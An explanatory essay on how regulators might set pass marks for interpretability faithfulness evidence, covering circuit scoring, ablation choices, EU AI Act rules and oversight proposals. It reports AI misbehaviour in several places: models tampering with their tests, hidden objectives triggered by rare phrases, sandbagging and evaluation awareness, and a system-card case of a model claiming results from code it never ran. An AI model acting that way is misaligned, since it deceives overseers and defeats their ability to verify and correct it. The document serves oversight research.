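# Setting regulatory pass marks for interpretability evidence about AI models

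## What faithfulness evidence is and why a regulator would need a pass mark

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Developers don't write the rules a language model uses to choose its words. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good, so the developer has a working system but no explanation of how it works. An interpretability researcher looks for the part of the computation that produces a given behaviour, then measures how closely that part, on its own, matches what the whole model does. The explanation and its measurements together are faithfulness evidence.

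A developer who submits such evidence to a regulator would send a filing containing the explanation, its scores, and the code and data behind them. An independent assessor would check the filing on the regulator's behalf. The scores vary by degree, but the regulator has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a licence or accept a filing. A pass mark is the rule that turns the scores into that decision. No regulator appears to have set one for interpretability evidence, and researchers have no ready-made one for regulators to adopt. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that still lacks agreed standards and clear signals of success.

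### How researchers score an explanation

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, and researchers know it well. Given the words "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", it should continue with "Mary". This is called the indirect object task because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

A language model gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher score means a higher probability of coming next. To measure the behaviour, researchers subtract the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a difference of 3 means the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John" (e³ ≈ 20), and a difference of 0 means both names are equally likely. Researchers average the difference over many prompts of the same form, with other names, places and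 objects.

The model has twelve layers of components between the input and those final scores. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information from earlier words in the text to later ones, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. That makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Components take the outputs of earlier components as input, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 such connections in the model.

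A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that an analyst believes produces the behaviour. For the indirect object task, it might contain some heads that detect that "John" occurs twice, some that lower the score of the repeated name, and some that copy the remaining name to the output.

The analyst tests the circuit by ablation, which means replacing the activity of chosen components to see how the output changes. The replacement could be a neutral value, such as zero or the component's average activity over many prompts. It could also be the component's activity when the model runs on a changed sentence, such as one in which Alice gives the apple, so that no name repeats.

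To get a faithfulness score, the analyst ablates everything outside the circuit and records how much of the preference for "Mary" remains. One common form of the score is

F = (d_circuit − d_empty) / (d_model − d_empty)

where d_model is the average score difference in the intact model, d_circuit the difference when only the circuit works normally, and d_empty the difference when the analyst has ablated every component. Take some invented figures. If the intact model shows a difference of 3.7, the circuit alone 3.0 and the fully ablated model 0.2, then F = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80, and the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour. The score can also go above 1, which happens when the ablation silences components that were working against the right answer. All of this depends on choices the analyst makes along the way, and the scores can move a good deal when those choices change.

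The formula measures sufficiency, which is whether the circuit alone produces the behaviour. The reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact, measures necessity, which is whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour. A circuit can have one property without the other. If the model has two separate routes to "Mary", each may be sufficient but neither necessary, because the other takes over. A single early head that every later step relies on may be necessary but unable to produce the behaviour by itself.

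Mahale ran the indirect object task through thousands of specifications, each a complete set of analytic choices, and applied a rule for admitting circuits. The rule admitted a circuit in 3,947 of 3,960 specifications when the metric was comprehensiveness, which measures necessity, and in 877 of 3,960 when the metric was sufficiency. The rule set its threshold relative to each metric, so the two counts are not strictly comparable. Even so, a developer free to report either property would have a clear reason to choose necessity.

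Faithfulness also differs from plausibility. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its readers and faithful if it describes what the model computes. A plausible explanation of the apple sentence is that the model identifies John as the giver and infers that the receiver must be the other person, which is roughly how a human reader would reason. But a model that always answered with the first name in the sentence would also answer "Mary". Opening the sentence with "When John and Mary" would expose that shortcut, if somebody thought to try it. Ablation tests the proposed mechanism more directly. If an explanation describes certain heads as the detectors of the repeated "John", and the preference for "Mary" remains after those heads are removed, then either the explanation is wrong or the model has a backup that the explanation leaves out.

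The indirect object task is useful for teaching, but it is a poor stand-in for the models a regulator would worry about. Orgad and colleagues observe that many studies of this kind examine how small models predict a single next word, whereas people use language models to write long texts, so the findings may not carry over. Most of the methods also need direct access to weights and internal activity. Unless the law requires otherwise, the developer of a proprietary model sets the terms of that access.

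### Who might ask for a pass mark

The nearest candidate for such a regulator is a body that checks technical documentation. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write this documentation, and national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that member states designate to assess products) rely on it to judge compliance. Mahale had such a body in mind when testing whether circuit evidence stays consistent under different reasonable settings, and found that it did not on GPT-2 small.

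A licensing body would more likely treat the pass mark as one of several conditions for releasing a model. It might want to know, for example, whether a model refuses dangerous requests because of what they ask for or because of some surface feature of the test prompts. Developers already do some of this work themselves. Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of internal activity during a safety audit of its language model, Claude, as a demonstrated use of interpretability. Having an outside body rule on such an analysis would go further than current practice.

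The hardest decision for a regulatory body would be whether to let halted training resume. Suppose a developer stops a training run because the model has begun tampering with its own tests, and reports some weeks later that it has found the responsible circuit and removed the cause. The body would then have to judge whether that explanation is good enough to justify resuming. This is the case in which a convincing but mistaken explanation would do the most damage.

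Government buyers could also ask for interpretability evidence. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems for high-stakes work and count a poor understanding of a system's inner workings as part of its cost. Agencies would then need a way to rank systems by interpretability. The memo suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could develop standard metrics, but acknowledges that this may be premature given the state of the research.

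These bodies would all need help understanding the evidence they receive. According to Orgad and colleagues, policymakers work from summaries of a whole system's fairness or compliance. Circuit discovery instead tends to produce statements like "layers 7 and 9 interact together".

### What EU law requires now

The AI Act requires several kinds of explanation but sets no fidelity threshold for any of them. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up documentation with at least the elements in Annex IV. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" in point 2(b), and in point 2(e) an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers, the organisations using the system, to interpret its outputs. Point 2(g) requires the metrics used to test accuracy, robustness and compliance, along with test reports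 dated and signed by the people responsible. Point 4 requires a description of why the performance metrics suit the system. A provider could include a circuit and its faithfulness score in this documentation, but the annex doesn't require a score or give the assessor a basis for deciding whether 0.80 is good enough.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system in use be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available" (Springlex, *Article 14 Human oversight*). It sets no minimum accuracy for those tools.

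The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer's decision significantly affects them and rests on the output of a listed high-risk system. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Whether an explanation is clear and meaningful depends mostly on what the reader gets from it, so a plausible but unfaithful one might seem to qualify. A court may well interpret "meaningful" as requiring accuracy, but the article gives it no way to measure accuracy.

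The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left Article 14, Article 86 and the documentation points in Annex IV unchanged but postponed most of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 14 and the duty to file documentation now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III lists, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Article 86 is in a different chapter and still applies from 2 August 2026, the date artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* also gives. It is uncertain how far Article 86 applies in practice before December 2027, because the right applies to high-risk systems and the amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

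The amending regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It now directs the Commission to request standards from the European standardisation bodies without undue delay. If Europe ever adopts a pass mark, it would likely appear in a standard, since Annex IV already requires providers to list the harmonised standards they have applied or describe in detail what they did instead.

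### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

In the United States, legislation has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that this could change when Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January. Much of the autumn's debate concerned two essays by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed embedding outside evaluators in each leading company, setting common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments where possible. Pacing, Amodei wrote, does not mean halting model training. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits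 on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of the speed limit internally. Amodei again rejected a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, that AI's benefits are great, and that building it safely is possible. Neither essay's proposals name interpretability evidence. In the second essay, Amodei counts "how well we can look inside it" among the things that decide whether people lose control of a model, but discusses this as a contribution to safety in general and does not suggest that developers file interpretability results for a regulator to score.

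In 2025 Amodei had tied interpretability more closely to permission to use a model. He argued that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour. The 2026 proposals could include a pass mark under testing and auditing. They would also allow more than one pass mark, since Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor that states may exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports this position in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

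Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, pointed to the first essay's concession that, although Anthropic's risk reports and model descriptions run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A regulatory filing would have the same weakness if the developer chose which scores to report, and a rule fixed in advance is one remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's comparison in the same essay between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that bank supervision works only because serious government penalties back it up. A pass mark would likewise be only a recommendation unless developers faced penalties for failing it.

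### The two errors

Any pass mark will sometimes give the wrong result. False acceptance means passing an explanation that is wrong, and false rejection means failing one that is right. Manufacturers who inspect goods by sample call these errors consumer's risk and producer's risk, because the buyer suffers when a bad batch is accepted and the maker suffers when a good batch is rejected.

Both errors concern the explanation, not the safety of the model. A correct explanation may reveal a dangerous mechanism. The filing would then pass on faithfulness, but the regulator would have a good reason to refuse the licence.

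Raising the cutoff, the score a filing must reach to pass, reduces the number of wrong explanations accepted but increases the number of right ones rejected. Suppose an assessor receives 100 filings, 80 with right explanations and 20 with wrong ones. The right explanations tend to score higher, but the two groups' scores overlap. The figures below are invented.

| Cutoff | Right explanations that fail | Wrong explanations that pass |
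|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 0.90 | 24 of 80 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

Raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.90 rejects six more wrong explanations and sixteen more right ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the decision the explanation supports. If a training run was stopped because the model was tampering with its tests, a regulator might readily accept the higher cutoff, since wrongly rejecting an explanation delays the run, while wrongly accepting one lets it continue with the fault still in place. For routine documentation of a low-stakes product, the same cutoff could be hard to defend, particularly if most of the failures are at small firms.

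The table also relies on knowing which explanations are right, and no real assessor knows that. The regulator would have to estimate both error rates, for instance from test models with a known mechanism planted in them. Changing the cutoff cannot lower both rates at once. Lowering both requires scores that separate right explanations from wrong ones more cleanly, which takes more prompts, more behaviours or better tests, all of which cost money.

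## Stating the claim and deciding how much the evidence may count for

Before anyone can score an explanation, the developer has to say exactly what it explains. Suppose a developer writes, "We understand how our model refuses dangerous requests." "Our model" may mean last month's version or next month's, "dangerous" could cover anything from lock-picking to nerve gas, and "understand" is not tied to any standard. No experiment could show this claim to be wrong, because if an assessor found prompts on which the explanation failed, the developer could reply that it never covered those prompts.

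A hypothetical filing makes a narrower claim: "This model uses circuit C to decline requests for help with biological weapons." The claim names a behaviour and a mechanism, but an assessor would still need to know which model it covers, which requests count and which components make up C. The developer could fill those gaps as follows.

| Part of the claim | Bad wording | Wording that can fail | What would prove it wrong |
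|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | "our model" | The released weights, with a cryptographic fingerprint of the file | The developer tested a file with a different fingerprint |
| Behaviour | "refuses dangerous requests" | Declines to give practical help with making or spreading a biological weapon | The model gives such help |
| Context | none | Single messages in English, under the standard system prompt, without tools | The model gives such help under exactly these conditions |
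| Circuit | "we understand how" | The heads, MLPs and connections on an attached list, called C | The model still declines without C, or C alone does not make it decline |

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions the model reads before the user's message. The fingerprint matters because developers keep training their models, and training can change a circuit that an analyst found in an earlier version. This can happen before or after release, so a new set of weights needs new tests.

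"By way of circuit C" could mean that C is sufficient for the refusals, necessary for them, or both, and the developer should say which. The filing should also name the most likely rival explanation and the prompts that would distinguish it from the developer's claim. Here the obvious rival is that C reacts to words such as "anthrax". If so, C would also fire when a farmer asks about vaccinating cattle against anthrax, and it would not fire on a request that describes the bacterium without naming it.

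Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, propose a similar form for a voluntary pilot: the model reliably does a stated thing in a stated context, and a verifier can decide whether it does with prompts the developer has not seen. Their example is also a model that refuses detailed help with making biological weapons, in a submission under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. They use the circuit as evidence and leave it out of the claim. In a faithfulness filing, the claim has to include the circuit because the assessor is testing the circuit itself.

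### Causes and absences

The invented filing claims that one part of the model causes one behaviour. A developer can support this claim by identifying the part and intervening on it. Regulators will often care more about whether something is absent from the model, such as a hidden objective, a goal the model pursues but conceals from observers. To show that a hidden objective is absent, the developer would have to rule out every mechanism that could implement it, on every input that could trigger it.

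A perfect faithfulness score does very little to establish this. Suppose the model also contains a mechanism D, which gives full help with a weapon whenever the message includes a certain rare phrase. None of the test prompts includes the phrase, so D stays inactive. When the analyst ablates everything outside C, including D, the model declines exactly as before. The score of 1.00 is correct, because C does produce the refusals on those prompts, but the test can't distinguish an inactive mechanism from an irrelevant one.

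Adding more prompts helps only if the model behaves the same way under test as in use. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which subtracting an internal activity pattern linked to awareness of being evaluated raised the model's misalignment score from 0% to 8%. The 8% may not be the true rate either, since editing the activity could disturb the model in other ways, but the original 0% was poor evidence that misaligned behaviour was absent. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

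A developer can get part of the way by reporting a search instead of an absence. The claim would then be that a particular method looked for a particular kind of objective and found nothing, and that the same method finds such objectives at a known rate in models where researchers have planted them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator starts with a 5% suspicion that the objective is there, and that the method detects 90% of planted objectives and raises a false alarm in 1% of clean models. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

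0.05 × 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.5%

That is a useful reduction, but it depends on the 90% detection rate. An objective that arose in training, in a model that has learned to conceal it, may be much harder to find than one a researcher planted. If the method would catch only 30% of those, a search that finds nothing would leave the probability at about 3.6%, not far below where it started.

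### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests alone can show that a model has a capability, or put bounds on its bias and robustness, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A model that conceals such a property during testing produces the same test results as one without it. For those claims, they argue, regulators need evidence from inside the model, and interpretability is not yet mature enough to supply it alone.

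They call the resulting mismatch the audit gap. They place each law, standard or code on a five-step scale of access: querying the model, reading documents about it, partial access to its internals, full access to weights and training, and access under state authority. The gap is the distance between the access its accepted evidence assumes and the access independent verifiers can get. They rate it green if there is no gap, amber if a structured access arrangement could close it, and red if closing it would take access verifiers don't have at scale.

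The inventory has 21 rows. Seventeen are instruments dated after 2019, from 13 jurisdictions, and four are for comparison, including a vetoed California bill, SB-1047. The table has sixteen amber rows and three red ones (the AI Act's articles on high-risk systems, California's SB-53 and SB-1047), although the red total in the accompanying text is four. Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, is partly green because it is mostly limited to properties that outside tests can measure. The remaining row, a United Nations resolution, has no colour.

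The inventory is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four rows against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. They also describe the coding as partly a judgement about what verifiers ought to be able to obtain. The colours do not always follow the definition either. SB-53's row should be green by that definition, because the law accepts the developer's own tests and documents, and verifiers can already query models and read documents. Seth and Sankarapu coded it red because they infer that a meaningful report on catastrophic risk would have to cover properties such as hidden objectives, which those materials cannot verify. The inventory is more convincing as a list of places where the law seems to require more than the evidence it accepts can show.

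They propose a modest remedy in which legislators would write into the law what behavioural evidence can and cannot establish, and internal evidence would be added to the access that some developers already voluntarily give outside evaluators. In the pilot, a developer would support a claim about refusals in three ways. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, would predict whether a prompt calls for a refusal. Activation patching, the form of ablation that substitutes activity from another input, would identify the components that refusals depend on. A comparison of the model before and after safety training would show whether the mechanism appeared during that training. An independent body would set minimum scores beforehand, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the results failed to reproduce.

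Seth and Sankarapu reply to five objections:

- Better behavioural tests could be enough, as they are in aviation and medicine. They agree for properties that break down into measurable parts. For hidden objectives they disagree, partly because physics or chemistry limits how an aircraft or a medical device can fail, and nothing comparable limits a frontier model.
- Interpretability is too immature. They answer that this is why the pilot is voluntary, and that narrow methods already work when a developer cooperates. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate.
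- Internal evidence could be just as fragile, with a scientific gloss. They consider this the most serious objection, and reply that agreement between three different methods is worth more than any single result. If the pilot fails, they want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to support.
- The real obstacle is access. They reply that voluntary access today yields mostly behavioural evidence, and that full access to the weights would not make the internals easy to read.
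- Developers could instead use control protocols, which limit the damage a model can do whether or not it has bad aims. They answer that such protocols limit risk only while the protocol holds, whereas some laws ask about the model itself.

The reply about fragility is only partly convincing. Three methods can agree and all be wrong if they pick up the same surface feature of the prompts, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that a developer could train a model to produce a neat circuit that plays no real part in its behaviour in use. The pilot also does not address the problem that motivates it, because its claim form requires a behaviour that a verifier can score on a set of prompts, such as refusing to help with weapons. This excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A successful pilot would show that outsiders can reproduce internal evidence about a behaviour that tests can already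 observe, which is a sensible first step but still far from verifying that a hidden objective is absent.

### The case against an interpretability gate

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, accept that knowing how a model works is relevant to whether people should use it, but they call it a fallacy to make that knowledge the deciding condition for deployment. They would have regulators authorise a specific use after what they call calibrated verification, which draws on evidence about the model's internals, behavioural tests, independent review, and input from experts and affected people.

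One of their reasons is that a model's ability varies sharply between similar tasks. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one beyond its ability. A licence for the whole model would cover both kinds of task. Their other reason is that societies already authorise experts whose reasoning nobody can inspect. Surgeons must pass examinations, work within a defined role, accept liability and face losing the right to practise, but nobody requires an explanation of how their brains work.

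They also argue that understanding a fault does not always allow anyone to fix it. In a clinical study they cite, information about a hazard was detectable inside the model more often than it appeared in the model's output, a gap of 53 percentage points. If a developer wants to resume a halted training run after finding and removing a faulty circuit, an assessor who confirms the explanation of the fault has not confirmed that the repair worked, so the repair needs its own claim and tests.

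In place of a single gate, Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions for each use:

- most real use falls within the authorised domain
- someone can check the outputs
- someone monitors failures after release
- a named party is responsible
- affected people can appeal
- there are fixed triggers for withdrawing the system

Each condition scores 0 or 1, and the overall result is the lowest of the six scores, so one missing condition blocks authorisation. None of the six is a faithfulness score. Requiring all six is demanding even by the standards of medicine, which they treat as a relatively well-developed regime. A review they cite found that only 62 of 692 AI medical devices authorised in the United States (9%) had documents that included a prospective study for post-release surveillance.

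The surgeon comparison is weakest for models that may have hidden objectives, which is where Seth and Sankarapu's case is strongest. Monitoring and revocation work when failures occur one at a time and somebody can stop them. A surgeon with poor results harms some patients before the hospital notices, but a model with a hidden objective might behave well through every test and then fail in many places at once. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models can often tell an evaluation from real use and can underperform on purpose. They accept that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and they call such evidence necessary where no other signal is reliable. They deny only that it is sufficient, or that every deployment needs it.

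So the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Under either one, a good interpretability result would not be enough by itself to authorise a deployment, and none would be required where outside checks settle the matter. If a model writes proofs and software verifies each one, the regulator does not need a circuit-level explanation of the model. If the decision depends on what the model would do in situations that nobody can safely stage, tests of its outputs leave a gap that some internal evidence might narrow.

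A regulator could write two limits into the rule before it receives any filings. A pass would establish the explanation only for the stated model version, behaviour and context. A failure would block only the decisions that relied on the explanation.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes

The amount of evidence required, like the cutoff, should depend on what happens if the explanation is wrong. Safety engineers have worked this way for decades. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, has five levels based on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. At Level A, a failure could be catastrophic, and the developer must meet 71 objectives for planning, development and verification. Levels B, C and D have 69, 62 and 26 objectives, and Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, has none.

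The testing requirements also get stricter. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. Level B adds every outcome of every decision, and Level A adds a demonstration that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. This last requirement resembles a necessity test on a circuit, since both check whether one part affects the result when the rest stays fixed.

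IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. A system that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail less than one time in ten when needed to meet Level 1, and less than one time in 10,000 to meet Level 4. Higher levels also require a more independent assessment, so an independent person can assess a Level 1 function, but a Level 4 function requires an independent organisation. Engineers set the level after taking other protections into account, so a plant with a separate relief valve may need a lower level for its shutdown system.

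No regulator has adopted such a ladder for interpretability evidence, but one might look like this.

| Level | If the explanation is wrong | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's safety depends on it | A circuit in the documentation of a low-stakes product | A claim that can fail, with scores, code and data |
| 2 | Some people suffer limited, reversible harm | An explanation that helps staff oversee a hiring tool | The assessor also reruns the analysis on new prompts |
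| 3 | One of several barriers to severe harm may be weaker than it seems | The biological weapons filing, where separate filters also block such requests | Tests of both sufficiency and necessity, under several reasonable settings |
| 4 | Severe harm could follow with nothing else to stop it | Resuming a halted training run | Independent replication from scratch, trials on models with planted faults, and evidence that does not rely on circuits |

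Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. A filing can move between levels depending on what other safeguards the model has. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, runs with separate classifiers that can end a conversation or hand it to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). If those classifiers catch most requests for help with biological weapons, a mistaken account of the model's own refusals does less damage. If the developer released the weights publicly, the biological weapons filing would belong at Level 4, because users could then run the model without the classifiers.

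The comparison with engineering fails at the highest level. DO-178C can require 71 objectives because aircraft developers know how to meet them. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller-scale patching feasible today, under secure conditions, on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they describe full patching on models above 405 billion parameters as an aspiration. A regulator that applied Level 4 to a leading model might therefore receive no qualifying evidence. Lowering the requirement for that reason would defeat the purpose of the ladder. Engineers in the process industries face a milder version of this problem with Level 4 of IEC 61508, and they usually add another layer of protection so that they depend less on any single system. An AI developer could do the same, or the regulator could withhold approval until better evidence exists.

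### What developers now volunteer

Developers already publish some interpretability results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an alignment assessment in which Anthropic experimented with several interpretability methods, including attribution graphs, which trace how internal features influence one another and the output. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a full section of white-box analyses, which examine the model's internals. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also has a white-box section, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the parts under review.

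The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, gives an example of this evidence. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that produces a plain-language description of the model's internal activity at one point in a text. An investigator built on Claude read transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning and looked for places where these descriptions differed from or went beyond what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

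In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that in its runs the second version "wins decisively", although it had no tools for running code. The interpretability tool's description of the model's activity at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In another case, the model supported an emotionally dependent user well over many simulated months, while the descriptions suggested that it regarded the conversation as a graded exercise. Anthropic found ten such patterns, including awareness of wrongdoing and deliberately failing an evaluation, and did not consider any of them a sign of significant misalignment.

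These descriptions can be checked to some extent, because the model really had not run the game and the emotional conversation was a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives a more useful example, in which the tool helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. But a few good examples don't show how often the tool produces a convincing description that is wrong. The white-box section of the September card also reports no circuit and no faithfulness score.

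The sample would also be a problem for a regulator. The transcripts came from a pool that monitoring had already flagged, and all the internal activity came from an early snapshot of the model, so the results do not directly describe the released weights. Anthropic acknowledges in the same card that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessments. To file the browser game finding as evidence, the company would have to repeat the analysis on the released version, define what counts as fabrication, and report how often the tool signals fabrication when the model has run the code.

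## Fixing the measurement before fixing the number

A regulator that asks developers for circuits and faithfulness scores has to specify the formula, the ablation, the prompts and the averaging before it sets a pass mark. Without those details, assessors could not consistently apply a rule that a circuit must score at least 0.9, because researchers calculate faithfulness in several ways, and a circuit that scores 0.80 under one method can score 0.96 under another.

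### Four ways to score a circuit

The formula introduced earlier measures how much of the gap between the fully ablated model and the intact model the circuit recovers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this version in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, because its 0 and 1 both have clear meanings. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it shows the same preference as the intact model.

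Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, leave out the empty circuit and use one minus the relative difference from the full model:

F = 1 − |P_model − P_circuit| / P_model

P is whatever performance measure the analyst has chosen. A circuit that overshoots the model by 10% gets the same score, 0.90, as one that falls short by 10%. The formula does not measure how well the model performs the task. Wang and colleagues studied a model that was poor at several kinds of arithmetic until they trained it further, and its circuits scored above 80% on most of the tasks both before and after. Those scores are reasonable, since a circuit can faithfully reproduce a model's errors, but someone reading a filing could easily mistake 80% for the model's accuracy.

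Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of every possible next word instead of just two answers:

KL = Σ p_model(w) × log( p_model(w) / p_circuit(w) )

The sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses this measure at the last position of the prompt. Identical predictions give 0, and there is no upper limit. Lower is better, so a minimum pass mark of 0.9 would make no sense.

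The simplest measure is per-prompt disagreement, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. MIB uses a similar count to test claims about what a component represents. For example, an analyst might claim that a certain part of the model holds the carried 1 in 17 + 25. To test this, the analyst replaces that part's activity with its activity from 30 + 47, which has no carry, and checks whether the model now answers 32. The score is the share of such prompt pairs on which the model's answer matches the prediction.

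### One circuit, several scores

In an invented example, an analyst tests a circuit for refusing dangerous requests. The analyst measures the model's score for an opening that declines minus its score for an opening that complies. To ablate a component, the analyst replaces its activity with that component's average over other dangerous requests. The score difference is 5.0 in the intact model and 4.6 when everything outside the circuit is ablated. It is still 3.0 when the whole model is ablated, because the averages carry a general lean towards declining. For simplicity, the example assumes that every prompt gives these values and that the model has only two possible openings.

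| Measure | Circuit | Fully ablated model | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap recovered | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| One minus relative difference | 0.92 | 0.60 | 1 |
| KL divergence (natural logarithm) | 0.0006 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Prompts with a different answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a cutoff of 0.9, the circuit fails on the first measure and passes on the second. The second measure also gives a score of 0.60 to a model in which nothing works normally. Per-prompt disagreement does not distinguish the circuit from no circuit, because a model that tends to decline will decline in both cases.

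The baseline matters as much as the formula. If the analyst takes the averages over harmless requests instead, the fully ablated model might favor compliance by 5.0. If the circuit still shows 4.6, the share of the gap recovered is (4.6 + 5.0) / (5.0 + 5.0) = 0.96, although in practice the 4.6 would probably change too.

Both baselines are valid. With dangerous requests as the baseline, the score measures how well the circuit accounts for differences among refusals, while with harmless requests it measures how well the circuit accounts for the difference between refusing and helping. The hypothetical filing about biological weapons needs harmless requests as its baseline because its claim is about why the model declines requests about those weapons and not others.

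### What replaces the ablated activity

The main evidence that such choices matter in real models comes from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then rescored three published circuits under different methods:

- the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small
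- a "docstring" circuit, with which a four-layer model fills in the documentation of a Python function
- a "sports players" circuit, with which the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball

The study that first mapped the indirect object circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's score difference. Miller and colleagues measured the same circuit using other plausible methods and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%.

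One of the choices is the replacement value. Researchers call the three options described earlier zero, mean and resample ablation, the last of which uses activity from an altered prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for the model. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies between prompts and keep what the prompts share. For example, every indirect object prompt calls for a name, so mean ablation preserves the mechanism that makes the model produce a name. Zero ablation removes that mechanism too, so the circuit has to include it to score well.

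Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy model whose correct circuit they knew because it had been compiled from a short program. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every prompt. That connection is part of the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. An earlier study had tested search methods based on resample ablation against the zero-ablation circuit, and the methods appeared to make errors. When tested against the resample-ablation circuit, with two of the three methods adapted to work on connections, all three found it perfectly.

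More recent papers show that the problem persists, though not everywhere. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses resample ablation throughout but also reports a check with mean ablation. Under mean ablation, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B score 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scores 0.92. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies how a model learns from examples to add one to every sum. There, three kinds of ablation gave the same result, cutting off-by-one answers to 0% and returning ordinary addition to 100%.

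Some measurements also depend less than others on the kind of ablation used. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads, which take over when the usual ones fail. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone found the backups with an accuracy between 0.60 under zero ablation and 0.75 under mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's own method stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 across four kinds of ablation. A regulator could reasonably prefer tests whose results are this consistent, even if they cost more to run.

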